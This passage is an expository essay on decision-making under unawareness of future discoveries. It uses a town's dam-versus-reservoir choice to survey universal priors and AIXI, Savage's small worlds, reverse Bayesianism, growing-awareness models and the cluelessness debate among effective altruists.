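The more likely the town thinks a major discovery is, the less lopsided discoveries need to be to reverse the ranking. Over a long enough horizon, the choice may depend almost entirely on s rather than on the forecast of demand.

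The usual argument for symmetry is that the town knows nothing about an undescribed discovery that would make it more likely to favour one option than the other, so any other split would be arbitrary. The economist Burkhard Schipper proves a related result in *Revealed Unawareness* (2010). A person is unaware of an event exactly when her choices treat it as interchangeable with any incompatible event that she would need the same concepts to describe. His example is the buyer of a firm who has never thought of a certain lawsuit. She does not care whether the contract makes her or the seller responsible for it, or whether she must pay the seller extra if there is no lawsuit. A buyer who had thought of the lawsuit and given it a probability of zero would object to the extra payment, because she would be certain of having to make it.

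This result describes how unaware people choose, but it does not make the events equally likely. The buyer's indifference could cost her a great deal if the lawsuit is probable. Unlike the buyer, the town knows that its list is incomplete, so it can ask how the missing items are likely to affect its decision.

One difficulty is that an even split depends on how the town divides the possibilities. If it divides discoveries by which option they favour, each option gets half. It could instead divide them by kind, into new sources of water, unsuspected harms from large dams and new uses for a large lake. If the first two kinds favour the reservoir and each kind gets a third, s is 67 percent. When q is 30 percent, this makes the reservoir the better choice.

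The town also has some evidence that bears on s. A small reservoir leaves money unspent and most of the valley dry, so the town could more easily take up a new technology. A dam stores more water, which would help if people found valuable new uses for it. The town knows these facts today, and they may favour one option even though the town can't describe any particular discovery.

So the town needs an argument for the symmetry in each case. If it can't find one, it may not be justified in using a single value for q or s, and some philosophers would use a range instead. The figure of 120 also needs support, because it is the value of an outcome that nobody has imagined. Some theorists have proposed axioms for assigning such values.

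### Universal priors

A more ambitious proposal is to start with a list so long that nothing is missing. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence by combining every method of prediction that a computer program can express. Marcus Hutter, now at Google DeepMind, later used this idea to define AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under such a combination. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the combined prediction as:

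ξ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν

Each ν is a hypothesis about how the world responds to the agent's actions, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it. Simpler hypotheses therefore get more weight, and a hypothesis that needs 10 more bits than another gets about a thousandth of the weight.

A future in which somebody invents cheap desalination corresponds to programs that produce the observations people would make in that future. AIXI gives these programs some weight from the beginning, so it can use Bayes' rule to raise that weight in light of evidence and never has to add a new possibility.

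No computer can calculate these weights. According to Wyeth and Hutter, even near-optimal versions of AIXI are computable only in the limit. A machine could keep revising its answer until it settled on a good one, but nobody could be sure that it had settled. A town that has to build this year would need an approximation that uses a limited set of programs, which might again leave out a future discovery.

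The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. The choice of language matters less as data accumulates, but the town has to decide before it has any data on the discoveries of the next 40 years. A different language could change the share of weight on futures that favour the reservoir, so the town would still need to justify s if it used the universal prior.

Even AIXI's list is not quite complete. It covers only computable worlds, and AIXI is not computable, so in general no world on the list contains an exact copy of AIXI. Popper's proof concerned predictors that are part of the world they predict, and AIXI avoids the problem because it is not part of the world it predicts.

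A universal prior supplies probabilities for unimagined futures, but the agent must also know what each future is worth. In the original version of AIXI, a numerical reward comes with each observation and the agent maximises the discounted total, so somebody else has to judge the outcomes as they arrive. Wyeth and Hutter replace the rewards with a utility function over whole histories, which are complete sequences of actions and observations. For the town, this would be a rule that takes decades of meter readings, photographs and letters of complaint and returns a number. It would have to return a sensible number even for records full of inventions that nobody today would recognise.

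Wyeth and Hutter also require the utility function to be continuous, which means that two histories that agree for long enough must have almost the same utility. Otherwise there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can claim a single reward at any time, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if it claims at step t. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Discounting bounded rewards avoids the problem, because the very distant future then makes almost no difference to utility. The condition excludes a planner who cares only about whether knowledge keeps growing forever, since no finite stretch of history can determine whether it does.

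Some programs on the list predict the beginning of a history and then produce nothing more. If such a program gives the history so far a probability of 0.5 and each of its two possible continuations 0.2, it leaves the remaining 0.1 unassigned. No algorithm can find and remove all of these programs, so AIXI needs a way to value the missing probability.

Researchers have usually treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, which means the agent needs a utility for histories that stop. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death. They suggest treating it as ignorance instead. The missing 0.1 could be split between the two continuations in any proportion, which gives a set of probability distributions. They value a policy by its lowest expected utility over that set, which they calculate with a generalised average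 called a Choquet integral.

If the lowest possible reward is zero, the two interpretations agree, because the worst continuation is to get nothing from then on, which is worth the same as death. Otherwise they can lead to different choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a 50 percent chance that the predictions stop before the payment. The reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the agent still gets at least 1 at every step from then on, because the example allows no lower reward. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so it is the better choice.

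Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. They also mention that the agent could ignore programs that have stopped predicting and rescale the rest. So even this list ends in a kind of catch-all, and the agent's choice can depend on the value its designers give that catch-all.

### Savage's small worlds

Good proved his theorem within the decision theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage himself called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside what he termed a small world.

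Savage compared his own approach to decisions to the proverb "Look before you leap" and the opposing approach to "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". He thought each proverb was right in some situations. His son quotes the passage in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), a response to a book that attacks Savage's approach. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, people are in a small world if they can always look before they leap, and in a large world if there are bridges they cannot cross until they reach them.

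A small world is a simplified picture of a larger one, and as Schipper notes, each state in it stands for a set of states in the larger world. The town's state of "high demand" covers futures with cheap desalination and futures without it. This is harmless if the town's figures are correct averages over those futures. In the earlier example, desalination raises the reservoir's expected utility from 62 to 78. If the invention has probability p, the correct figure for the reservoir is 62 + 16p. The dam stays ahead unless p is above 37.5 percent, so the simple table gives the wrong answer only above that level.

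But the town could check this only if it had already thought of desalination. Savage admitted that he could not say how to choose a suitable small world. His theory describes consistent choices once a planner has chosen a small world, but it does not indicate when that world leaves out something important.

Defenders can reply that a catch-all turns a large world into a small one, because it leaves nothing off the list. This is logically true, but the town must still work out what each option is worth if the catch-all comes true, and that depends on things it cannot yet foresee. Savage's restriction therefore matters most where the ranking of options is sensitive to the catch-all, and little for a choice such as mending the only water main.

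### Logical omniscience

Some discoveries come from working out what people's existing knowledge implies, without any new observations. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example. In 1967, the year of Good's note, the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out a problem they pose for the standard theory. The rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1. Anyone who obeys them fully is already certain of every theorem that follows from her axioms, so she has no mathematical discoveries left to make.

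Halpern and colleagues' example of somebody looking for the proof of a famous conjecture does not fit the theory, because an ideal reasoner already gives the conjecture a probability of 1 if it is a theorem. Good's theorem would also give her no reason to do any calculation, even an effortless one, because she is already certain of the answer and seeing it cannot change her choice. Real engineers pay for computer simulations because they do not know what their own equations imply. Inventing a better desalination membrane may largely consist of working out the consequences of known chemistry.

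Later philosophers have relaxed the requirement, so that a reasoner can be unsure of a logical truth until she works it out and then revise her other beliefs. The town's engineers could then give a 30 percent probability to the claim that a particular membrane design would work. But they must be able to state the claim before they can give it a probability, so this approach again deals with uncertainty, not unawareness.

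AIXI has the opposite problem, because it is defined as having unlimited computing power. It can learn from new observations, but never from further calculation. An agent could therefore have AIXI's complete list of futures only if it had no need for much of the research that makes the future hard for people to predict.

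## Decision theories for agents whose awareness grows

Unlike AIXI, people sometimes have to lengthen their list of possibilities. Since the late 1990s, some economists and philosophers have taken a position between Deutsch's and that of the defenders of expected utility. They accept expected utility for choosing from whatever list a person has, and add rules for revising her probabilities and values when the list grows. On this view, the town would calculate as before and need the new rules only when somebody thought of something missing from its table.

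### Why a fixed list cannot represent unawareness

It might seem possible to do without new rules by writing down every state and describing the town as unaware of some of them. The economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) that this does not work. In the models they studied, an event is a set of states, and so is the fact that somebody knows the event or is unaware of it. They made three assumptions about unawareness:

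- Someone who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that she doesn't know.
- Nobody knows of a particular event that she is unaware of it, though she may know that she is unaware of something.
- Someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of her unawareness of it.

They also assumed, as standard models do, that people know whatever is true in every state. Write U(E) for the states in which the town is unaware of event E, K(E) for those in which it knows E, Ω for the set of all states and ¬ for "not". Then:

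U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Let E be the invention of desalination, and let U(E) be the set of states in which the town is unaware of E. Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a specific thing, so the statement "the town does not know that it is unaware of E" is true in every state. The town knows whatever is true in every state, so it knows this statement. But if the town is unaware of E, it is also unaware of its unawareness, and so does not know the statement. This is a contradiction, so U(E) must be empty. The same argument applies to any E, so the town is never unaware of anything.

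A weaker assumption, that people know whatever follows from what they know, doesn't help much. It allows the town to be unaware of desalination only if the town knows nothing at all.

A problem arises when a theory treats two sentences as the same event because they are true in the same states. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) gives the example of "it is raining or it is not raining" and a theorem of set theory. Both are true in every state, but someone who has never heard of set theory will treat them differently. Logical omniscience causes a similar problem for the standard theory.

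The result means that a single list cannot both contain everything and represent the town's limited view. Schipper's work on unawareness therefore uses separate lists for people with different levels of awareness. Other economists start with a short list and describe how it grows. The result does not count against using expected utility to choose from a given list.

### States built from options and outcomes

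Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, construct the list of states from the options and outcomes a person knows about, rather than taking it as given. Each state specifies which outcome each option would lead to, so m options and n outcomes give nᵐ conceivable states.

The town has two options and four outcomes, worth 100, 70, 50 and 20, so it can conceive of 16 states. It gives positive probability to only two of them, high demand and low demand, and considers the other 14 impossible. In high demand, for example, the dam leads to the outcome worth 100 and the reservoir to the one worth 70.

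Discovering a new outcome adds whole states to this list. Columbus planned for a lost ship or a safe arrival in India, but could not have listed a new continent as an outcome. If the town learned that the lake behind a dam can turn toxic, it would have five outcomes and 25 conceivable states. Discovering a new option splits each existing state according to what the option would lead to. Nuclear fission, for example, was a new way to produce electricity and explosions, both of which people already knew.

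People may also discover that a familiar action can lead to a familiar result, which they had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew of the bowls and the disease, but gave zero probability to a link between them. Karni and Vierø count this as a discovery too, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero.

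### Keeping the old ratios

A person's preferences before and after a discovery concern different lists, so a theory needs assumptions that connect them. Karni and Vierø assume that she follows expected utility on each list and that her ranking of gambles over familiar outcomes stays the same. For new outcomes, they add an axiom called awareness consistency, which says that the discovery does not change her preference between two options that differ only in their outcomes in the old states.

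This axiom determines how the old probabilities change. Suppose the town can bet on demand. A bet that pays 2 units of utility under high demand is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in expectation, and a bet that pays 3 under low demand is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the town is indifferent between them. The town then learns that the lake might turn toxic, in which case neither bet pays. By the axiom it must still be indifferent, so high demand must still be one and a half times as probable as low demand:

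P′(high) / P′(low) = P(high) / P(low)

Here P is the town's probability before the discovery and P′ its probability afterwards. If the town gives the toxic lake a probability of 0.2, it divides the remaining 0.8 between the old states in the ratio 3 to 2. Suppose that if the lake turned toxic, it would be worth 10 to the town and the reservoir would be worth 50.

| | High demand | Low demand | Toxic lake |
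|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.6 | 0.4 | not listed |
| Probability after | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| Dam | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Reservoir | 70 | 50 | 50 |

If scientists later showed that the lake could not turn toxic, Bayes' rule would return the town's probabilities from 0.48 and 0.32 to 0.6 and 0.4. Adding a state is the reverse of ruling one out, which is why the approach is called "reverse Bayesianism".

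A new option requires no such shift. If somebody offers the town a desalination plant, high demand splits into futures where the plant does well and futures where it does badly, and their probabilities still add up to 0.6.

However, reverse Bayesianism is compatible with any probability for the toxic lake. With the 0.2 used above, the dam is worth 56.4 and the reservoir 59.6, so the town should build the reservoir. If the probability were only 0.1, the dam would be worth 62.2 and the reservoir 60.8, so the town should build the dam. The choice changes at a probability of about 0.13.

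Karni and Vierø reply that their theory does not determine the probability of a new event, just as Savage's ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine the starting probabilities. The comparison is fair but of little help to planners, who can often base starting probabilities on a record of past demand but may have no record at all for something they have only just thought of.

*Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows that the remaining probabilities can be determined if the results of different options are statistically independent. A person then needs only the probability that the newly discovered option or link has a given result, and can multiply to get the probability of every state. For example, whether fracking contaminates groundwater probably has nothing to do with whether imported liquefied gas catches fire. But the risks of catching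 HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex are related, since both depend on how common the virus is.

The town's options fail this test, because the dam and the reservoir both depend on demand. The town would also need to know how the new possibility correlates with the old ones. Even where independence holds, Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the person learns the probability of the new result as part of the discovery. That may happen when a medical trial reveals a side effect and its frequency together, but it is less likely when somebody merely realises that a large lake could turn toxic.

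In a model by Grant, Meneghel and Tourky, a person has a range of probabilities after her awareness grows, and the range narrows to a single probability as she learns more.

### A utility for the unknown outcome

A planner who follows reverse Bayesianism revises her list of possibilities after each discovery and then acts as if it were complete, even if it has proved incomplete many times. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) let her expect further discoveries by adding an outcome x, meaning "none of the known outcomes", and building the states as before.

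Their example is a patient who must choose between an established medicine and a new one. Each can succeed, fail or have an effect, x, that nobody has thought of, which gives nine states. The patient can fully describe four of them, but in the other five at least one medicine has effect x.

We must then infer from the patient's preferences how good or bad she expects x to be. Nobody can hand over an outcome that nobody has discovered, so Karni and Vierø use only bets that somebody could settle. These bets can promise x, described as "the new thing, whatever it is", only in states where something new turns up, and not in states where both medicines have familiar results. If the patient's preferences over these bets satisfy the axioms, they determine a probability for each state and a utility for x.

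Suppose success is worth 100 and failure 0, and the established medicine succeeds 70 percent of the time and has no unknown effects. The new one succeeds 72 percent of the time, fails 18 percent of the time and has an unknown effect 10 percent of the time. Then:

EU(established) = 0.70 × 100 = 70

EU(new) = 0.72 × 100 + 0.18 × 0 + 0.10 × u(x) = 72 + 0.1 × u(x)

The patient should take the new medicine only if u(x) is above −20. If she sets u(x) at −50, the new medicine is worth 67 and she will choose the established one. She may still bet that the new medicine is more likely to succeed. Karni and Vierø point out that this choice and this bet together reveal her awareness of unawareness. If she considered only success and failure, she would take the medicine she bet on.

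This goes further than the simple catch-all calculation, which assumed a value for an undescribed discovery without explaining how to obtain that value. According to Karni and Vierø, adding a catch-all outcome to a standard model with fixed states would require people to consider receiving that outcome for certain, which presupposes that it exists. Such a model also could not represent how the probability of another discovery changes after people make one.

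In their own model, a discovery splits the states that involved x. The fully described states keep their probability ratios to one another, and so do the groups of states that come from each incompletely described one, but the balance between the two sets can change. Suppose the town starts with probabilities of 0.48 for high demand, 0.32 for low demand and 0.2 for something unknown, and then discovers that the lake can turn toxic. It might give the toxic lake 0.1 and keep 0.1 for other surprises, leaving the probabilities of high and low demand unchanged. Or it might still give other surprises 0.2. If the toxic lake then gets 0.1, high and low demand must fall to 0.42 and 0.28.

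The sensible response depends on the discovery. Karni and Vierø suggest that finding new regions of the Earth left fewer to find, whereas discovering atoms and the structure of DNA revealed how much more there was to learn. The model allows for both cases but does not determine which applies, so the planner again has to supply the figure.

Karni and Vierø interpret the utility of x as an attitude to the unknown, high for someone excited by it and low for someone afraid of it. The theorem shows that a person with consistent preferences acts as if she had such a utility, but not that it accurately predicts how much she will like what she finds. Deutsch could accept the theorem and still say that optimism about the unknown is no reason for the town to build a dam.

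A single value for x is also too crude for many choices. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, notes that someone might expect good surprises from using AI in radiology and bad ones from using it in warfare. She therefore lets a person distinguish several kinds of unknown outcome, such as a pleasant surprise and a terrible one. An example of a pleasant surprise is the discovery of Viagra's effect on erections, which researchers noticed while testing its active ingredient as a treatment for another condition. Fear of a terrible one was common with COVID-19 vaccines, which many people worried would have unknown harms.

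This change is important for the town because its choice depends less on its attitude to surprises in general than on whether the dam's surprises will be worse than the reservoir's. But the different kinds of unknown exist only in the chooser's mind. An outsider can check that something unlisted has happened, but not whether the chooser had expected it to be pleasant or terrible. A contract therefore cannot refer to the difference, and an outsider who assumes a single value for x may mistake reasonable choices for irrational ones.

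### Planning over many periods

These models allow for one discovery at a time, but dozens may occur during a 40-year plan. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the approach to a decision tree whose later branches depend on earlier discoveries.

Suppose there are two actions and only one known outcome. After one period, each action has led either to the known outcome or to something new, which makes four possibilities. If neither action revealed anything new, the next period again has four possibilities. If one action revealed something new, there are now two known outcomes plus "something else", so the next period has nine. If both did, the next period has 16. There are therefore 4 + 9 + 9 + 16 = 38 histories after two periods, and 618 after three. A standard tree that began with four branches would have 16 histories after two periods and 64 after three.

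Nobody could plan for each of these futures in detail, since many of them differ only in which unknown thing people will have discovered. Vierø assumes that the planner treats such outcomes as interchangeable until she discovers them. At any time t, the planner chooses the plan with the highest value of:

u(cₜ) + E[ Σ βᵏ × u(ĉₜ₊ₖ) ]

Here u(cₜ) is the utility of what she consumes now, β is the discount factor, and ĉₜ₊ₖ is her current estimate of what she will consume k periods later. The sum covers all later periods. She calculates the expectation E with her current probabilities and uses her current forecast of a utility function that later discoveries may change.

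In a standard decision tree, a plan that is best at the outset remains best at every later point. Vierø keeps only a forward-looking version of this property. The planner expects to carry out her plan, but may abandon it when her awareness grows. She can still say that the old plan was right given what she knew at the time. Similarly, the town could regret its dam after a discovery without admitting that it had reasoned badly.

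Vierø applies the model to the price of an asset whose returns may take forms nobody has seen before. Each discovery changes what investors expect to earn and how they weigh present against future consumption, so prices and price forecasts both fluctuate more than they would if awareness did not grow.

The model answers one of Deutsch's complaints, because it lets a planner calculate without knowing the steps ahead. However, at every point in the tree, she must still supply probabilities for making discoveries and a value for what she will find. The set of actions also stays fixed, so she can anticipate new outcomes of existing actions but not new actions. Karni and Vierø's model of the unknown outcome has the same restriction. Neither model covers the expectation that somebody will invent an option like cheap desalination, although such inventions are central to Deutsch's case.

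### When the discovery is itself evidence

Under reverse Bayesianism, thinking of a new possibility gives people no reason to change their minds about the relative probability of the old ones. Piermont argues that it often does. He describes a card player who is confident that he and his opponent both know the rules, so he concludes from her strange moves that she is irrational. The player then learns that the game has two variants. He doesn't know which one she is playing, or even what the other rules are, but he now considers it much more likely that she is playing sensibly.

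Piermont proposes a rule, extended Bayesianism, for cases where people discover a possibility and receive evidence about it at the same time. Suppose a patient might have disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The patient cannot simply apply Bayes' rule, because he had no probability for C2.

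Under Piermont's rule, he acts as if he had first divided the old probability of C between the variants and then ruled out C2. If he divides it equally, each variant gets 1/8:

| | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After dividing C | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| After ruling out C2 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 |

A is still twice as likely as B, because the evidence rules out no part of either. But A has gone from twice as likely as C to four times as likely. The ratio of two old possibilities' probabilities can change, but only if the evidence rules out part of at least one of them. If the doctor had mentioned the variants without ruling one out, all the old ratios would have stayed the same. Reverse Bayesianism is therefore a special case of Piermont's rule.

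The rule does not require an equal division. If the patient had given 1/5 to C1 and 1/20 to C2, his final probability for A would be about 0.53 instead of 0.57. Two people with the same starting probabilities and the same evidence can therefore both satisfy the rule and reach different final probabilities.

This freedom is greatest when a discovery affects every old state. Suppose the town learns that rainfall in its region follows a long cycle it had never heard of, and that a dry phase has just begun. Every old state could occur in either phase, so the evidence rules out part of each one. Piermont compares such discoveries to paradigm shifts. The only remaining restriction is that anything the town used to consider impossible must remain so. The town could therefore change its probability of high demand from 60 percent to 10 percent or 90 percent.

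Piermont considers this a virtue, because the town's old beliefs imply nothing about how rainfall cycles relate to demand. That seems right as an account of consistency, but it also means the theory gives a long-range planner the least guidance when a discovery overturns her whole understanding of the problem.

### Do the old ratios deserve to survive?

Anna Mahtani challenges the fixed ratios in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021). In one of her examples, a guest in a shared flat hears somebody singing in the shower. The guest believes that only the landlord and a tenant called Bob live there. Suppose she gives each a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. It then occurs to her that there might be another tenant.

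At the start, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" were equally likely, because she thought Bob was the only tenant. If the probability of each keeps its old ratio to the probability of "the landlord is singing", the two must remain equally likely. The probability that only the other tenant is singing is then zero, so she can never take the new possibility seriously.

Karni and Vierø could reply that their rule applies to the old states, not to every description of them. After the discovery, "a tenant is singing" covers a new state as well as an old one, so its probability ratio need not stay the same. This avoids the contradiction but makes the rule depend on which description the guest treats as the old state.

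The choice of description matters more in another of Mahtani's examples. Someone is about to toss a fair coin, and an onlooker believes that all such coins have a lion on the tails side. He gives heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. He then learns that some of these coins have a picture of Stonehenge instead. If he treats Stonehenge as a new state and keeps the ratio between the probabilities of heads and the lion, the probability of heads must fall below 0.5, which is absurd for a fair coin. The sensible response is to keep heads at 0.5 and divide the 0.5 for tails between the two pictures.

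The town faces the same problem. When it thought of the toxic lake, it took probability from high and low demand in proportion. But the algae that poison a lake might grow only when low demand leaves the water still. In that case, the whole 0.2 should come from low demand, and the probabilities should be 0.6 for high demand, 0.2 for low demand with clean water and 0.2 for the toxic lake. The dam is then worth 66 and the reservoir 62, whereas under fixed ratios the reservoir was worth 3.2 more than the dam.

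So awareness consistency is a substantive assumption about the discovery, and the town needs a reason to believe it. The assumption is reasonable when the new possibility has no particular connection with any old one. When it does have one, the town should use what it knows about causes, in this case how algae grow. This fits Deutsch's view that probabilities need explanations, but it doesn't support his stronger claim that planners can have no legitimate probabilities for the effects of new ideas.

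### Expecting awareness to grow in a particular direction

The town might also ask how future discoveries are likely to change its present opinions. Steele and Stefánsson examine whether a person can rationally expect her awareness to grow in a particular direction. Under a long-standing principle called reflection, a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later, provided she trusts the way she will form them. For example, someone who is sure that tomorrow's evidence will make her more confident of rain should already be more confident. Steele and Stefánsson consider a version of this principle for growing awareness, which they call awareness reflection.

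Suppose the town sees a 30 percent chance that a discovery will cut the dam's expected utility from 68 to 48, and expects no change otherwise. On average it expects a later estimate of:

0.3 × 48 + 0.7 × 68 = 62

If the town trusts its later judgement, it should value the dam at 62 today, the same as the reservoir. It cannot consistently keep the estimate at 68 while expecting discoveries to lower it. A planner who accepts awareness reflection therefore never expects growing awareness to raise or lower her estimates on balance, because she has already allowed for any change she could foresee.

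The agent can still think that good surprises are more likely than bad ones, or the reverse. The town may have watched other towns discover harms from their dams, and can lower its estimate for that reason. But once the estimate accounts for the direction of future surprises, the town cannot count that direction again as an argument against the dam.

The principle applies only to opinions that the town can already express, such as how the dam compares with the reservoir, so it is no objection that the town cannot have expectations about opinions it lacks the concepts to form. The condition of trust raises a more serious difficulty. A town that expects its residents to come to prize a free-flowing river may not know whether this change would reflect better judgement or only different taste. If it is only a change of taste, reflection gives the town no reason to adopt the new opinion in advance.

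### Experiments on unforeseen events

Christoph Becker and colleagues tested whether people keep their old ratios, as they should under reverse Bayesianism, in two preregistered experiments in which participants met events they had not foreseen. The participants did not systematically depart from reverse Bayesianism when they revised their beliefs, though they did not seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reasonable way to foresee one. Chakravarty and colleagues also cite the work as consistent with the rule.

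These results support reverse Bayesianism as a description of behaviour in simple situations. They do not resolve Mahtani's objection, which rests on examples where the new possibility has a known connection to one of the old ones. They also fit Karni and Vierø's earlier model, in which people act as if their list of possibilities were complete, at least as well as the later model, in which people expect surprises.

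Choices alone provide a weaker test. Chakravarty and colleagues report that Chambers and Hayashi showed in 2018 that reverse Bayesianism does not uniquely predict how people will choose among the options actually open to them after they discover a new outcome. An experimenter who sees the town switch from the dam to the reservoir cannot tell whether the town changed the relative probabilities of high and low demand or just gave the toxic lake a large probability.

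Other experiments test the assumption that discoveries leave people's attitudes to familiar gambles unchanged. Karni and Vierø cite one by Ma and Schipper, who could not reject this assumption, and one by Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov, who found that people's attitudes to risk changed after they had been in a situation where they did not know all the possible states. Ma and Schipper suggest that participants in the latter study may have suspected that the experimenters were still hiding something. If so, the change may reflect participants' feelings about further surprises rather than about risk.

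## Suspending judgement, and choosing plans that hold up widely

Theories of growing awareness still need a probability and a value for whatever the planner has not thought of yet, and some philosophers think that no single figure is justified. On this view, each option has a range of expected utilities, and comparing two options' ranges may not settle which is better. One response is to accept that the options are unranked. Another, popular with policy analysts, is to stop looking for the best plan and choose one that does acceptably well in many different futures.

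### The argument from unawareness

An impartial altruist gives weight to everyone's welfare, however far away they are in space or time. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that this concern cannot justify preferring any action to any other. He made the case in a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, reduces it to three premises:

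1. The normative premise: to prefer an action for its total consequences, it is not enough that a rule of thumb favours it. You must in some sense expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could weigh every possible consequence, would give it the higher expected value.
2. The conceptual premise: if your understanding of two actions' consequences is too coarse, you have no grounds for expecting your idealised self to rank either one higher, or to rank them equal.
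3. The empirical premise: because of unawareness, everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

The conclusion applies only to impartial altruism and other far-reaching value systems. People can still be honest or compassionate for other reasons. DiGiovanni also thinks they can trust their judgement about more local goals if they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. The town's 40-year plan falls between local and far-reaching goals, because its engineers know a lot about pipes but very little about what will have been invented by year 35.

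The philosopher Andreas Mogensen earlier argued in "Maximal Cluelessness" that many of the priorities of effective altruists conflict with reasonable assumptions about choice under deep uncertainty. He relied on the maximality rule, which DiGiovanni adapts.

### Expected value as a set of numbers

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, replaces the single expected value with "unawareness-inclusive expected value". The planner lists every hypothesis she is aware of and adds a catch-all. She divides each entry into more specific versions and gives each version a value. Her evidence does not fix how likely the versions are, so she uses a set of probability distributions, P, instead of one. The value of a strategy s is then a set of numbers:

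UEV(s) = { EVₚ(s) : p in P }

One strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in P. If neither does, the two are incomparable, unless their expected values are equal under every distribution.

Suppose the town thinks that the probability q of an unlisted discovery could be anything from 0.02 to 0.30. As before, such a discovery would make the reservoir worth 120 and the dam 70.

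| q | Dam | Reservoir | Reservoir's advantage (56q − 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 68.0 | 63.2 | −4.9 |
| 0.107 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 68.6 | 79.4 | 10.8 |

The dam is better at one end of the range for q and the reservoir at the other, so neither is better overall. They are not equally good either. If they were, a grant that made the reservoir worth 2 more would make it the better plan, but its advantage over the dam would then run from −2.9 to 12.8, so the dam could still be better. A narrower range for q can make it possible to rank them. If q were between 0.02 and 0.10, the dam would be better throughout, though by only 0.4 at the upper end.

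The town could take the middle of the range, but DiGiovanni thinks this would bring back precision that the evidence does not support. He also rejects the assumption that unknown considerations cancel out. When people discover a new consideration, they learn something about the ones they are still missing, and he sees no reason the update should leave the two sides exactly balanced. A commenter answered that this was good news, since anyone who knows which way her estimates are biased can correct them. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions and does not show how to combine them.

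Some of that evidence concerns how people come up with hypotheses. A bias towards action may help them think of reasons to intervene, while some kinds of risk aversion draw more attention to possible harms. Their hypotheses also depend on what they read and whom they talk to. The possibilities anyone thinks of are therefore unlikely to be a representative sample of all the possibilities.

DiGiovanni's worked example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from disempowering people. In one version, the research makes a future run by rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely and a future run by relatively benevolent humans 1 point more likely. If the human future is worth 2 on his scale, the research's total value is +0.0058. If that future is worth 0.2, the total is −0.0122. DiGiovanni says he made up the exact numbers, because his point is that nobody has grounds for narrower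 ranges. The example shows how an expected value can change sign, but the case for such wide ranges has to come from his arguments about bias and coarse hypotheses.

### Attacks on the normative premise

The forum's August 2026 essay competition for critiques of the argument drew 76 entries. According to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, the three judges said the entries had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument survived, since the judges were DiGiovanni himself, Mogensen, and Jesse Clifton, who had supplied some of its key points.

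*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), a reply by the philosopher Richard Chappell published too late for the competition, uses an example from Caspar Hare to attack the normative premise. A traveller has no preference between an Alpine holiday and a beach holiday, and adding $20 to either would not change that. The tickets are in two sealed bags, she doesn't know which is in which, and one bag also contains $20. She should take the bag with the money, even though she knows she would have no preference once she saw the tickets. So an option can be the better prospect even if the chooser would refuse to rank the options if she were better informed.

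The example works because, as far as the traveller knows, the bags differ only by $20. The town's choice between a dam and a reservoir is different, because the town knows facts about both that bear on how later discoveries would affect each one. DiGiovanni replies that arguments like Hare's do not show which option has the better expected consequences on the evidence people actually have.

Chappell also argues that consequences nobody can foresee give no reason for or against an action, so people should choose based on the ones they can foresee. On this view, saving a child's life has an expected value of one life saved, however little anyone knows about the distant future. He admits that choosing is harder when people can see conflicting considerations and don't know how to weigh them, but he regards this as an ordinary difficulty that calls for judgement. DiGiovanni thinks that people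 face this harder problem with nearly all long-run effects.

Chappell links the effects we can see to those we can't by proposing that actions that look good in the short run are more likely than not to be good in the long run. For instance, he thinks it reasonable to expect that starting a nuclear war would be worse for the world than not starting one, and he is more confident of this than of DiGiovanni's three premises taken together. A critic replied that the survivors might build a more peaceful civilisation, and asked why anyone should trust Chappell's guess over the opposite one. Chappell answered that a sceptic could ask the same about any philosophical belief, including the belief that the past is a guide to the future.

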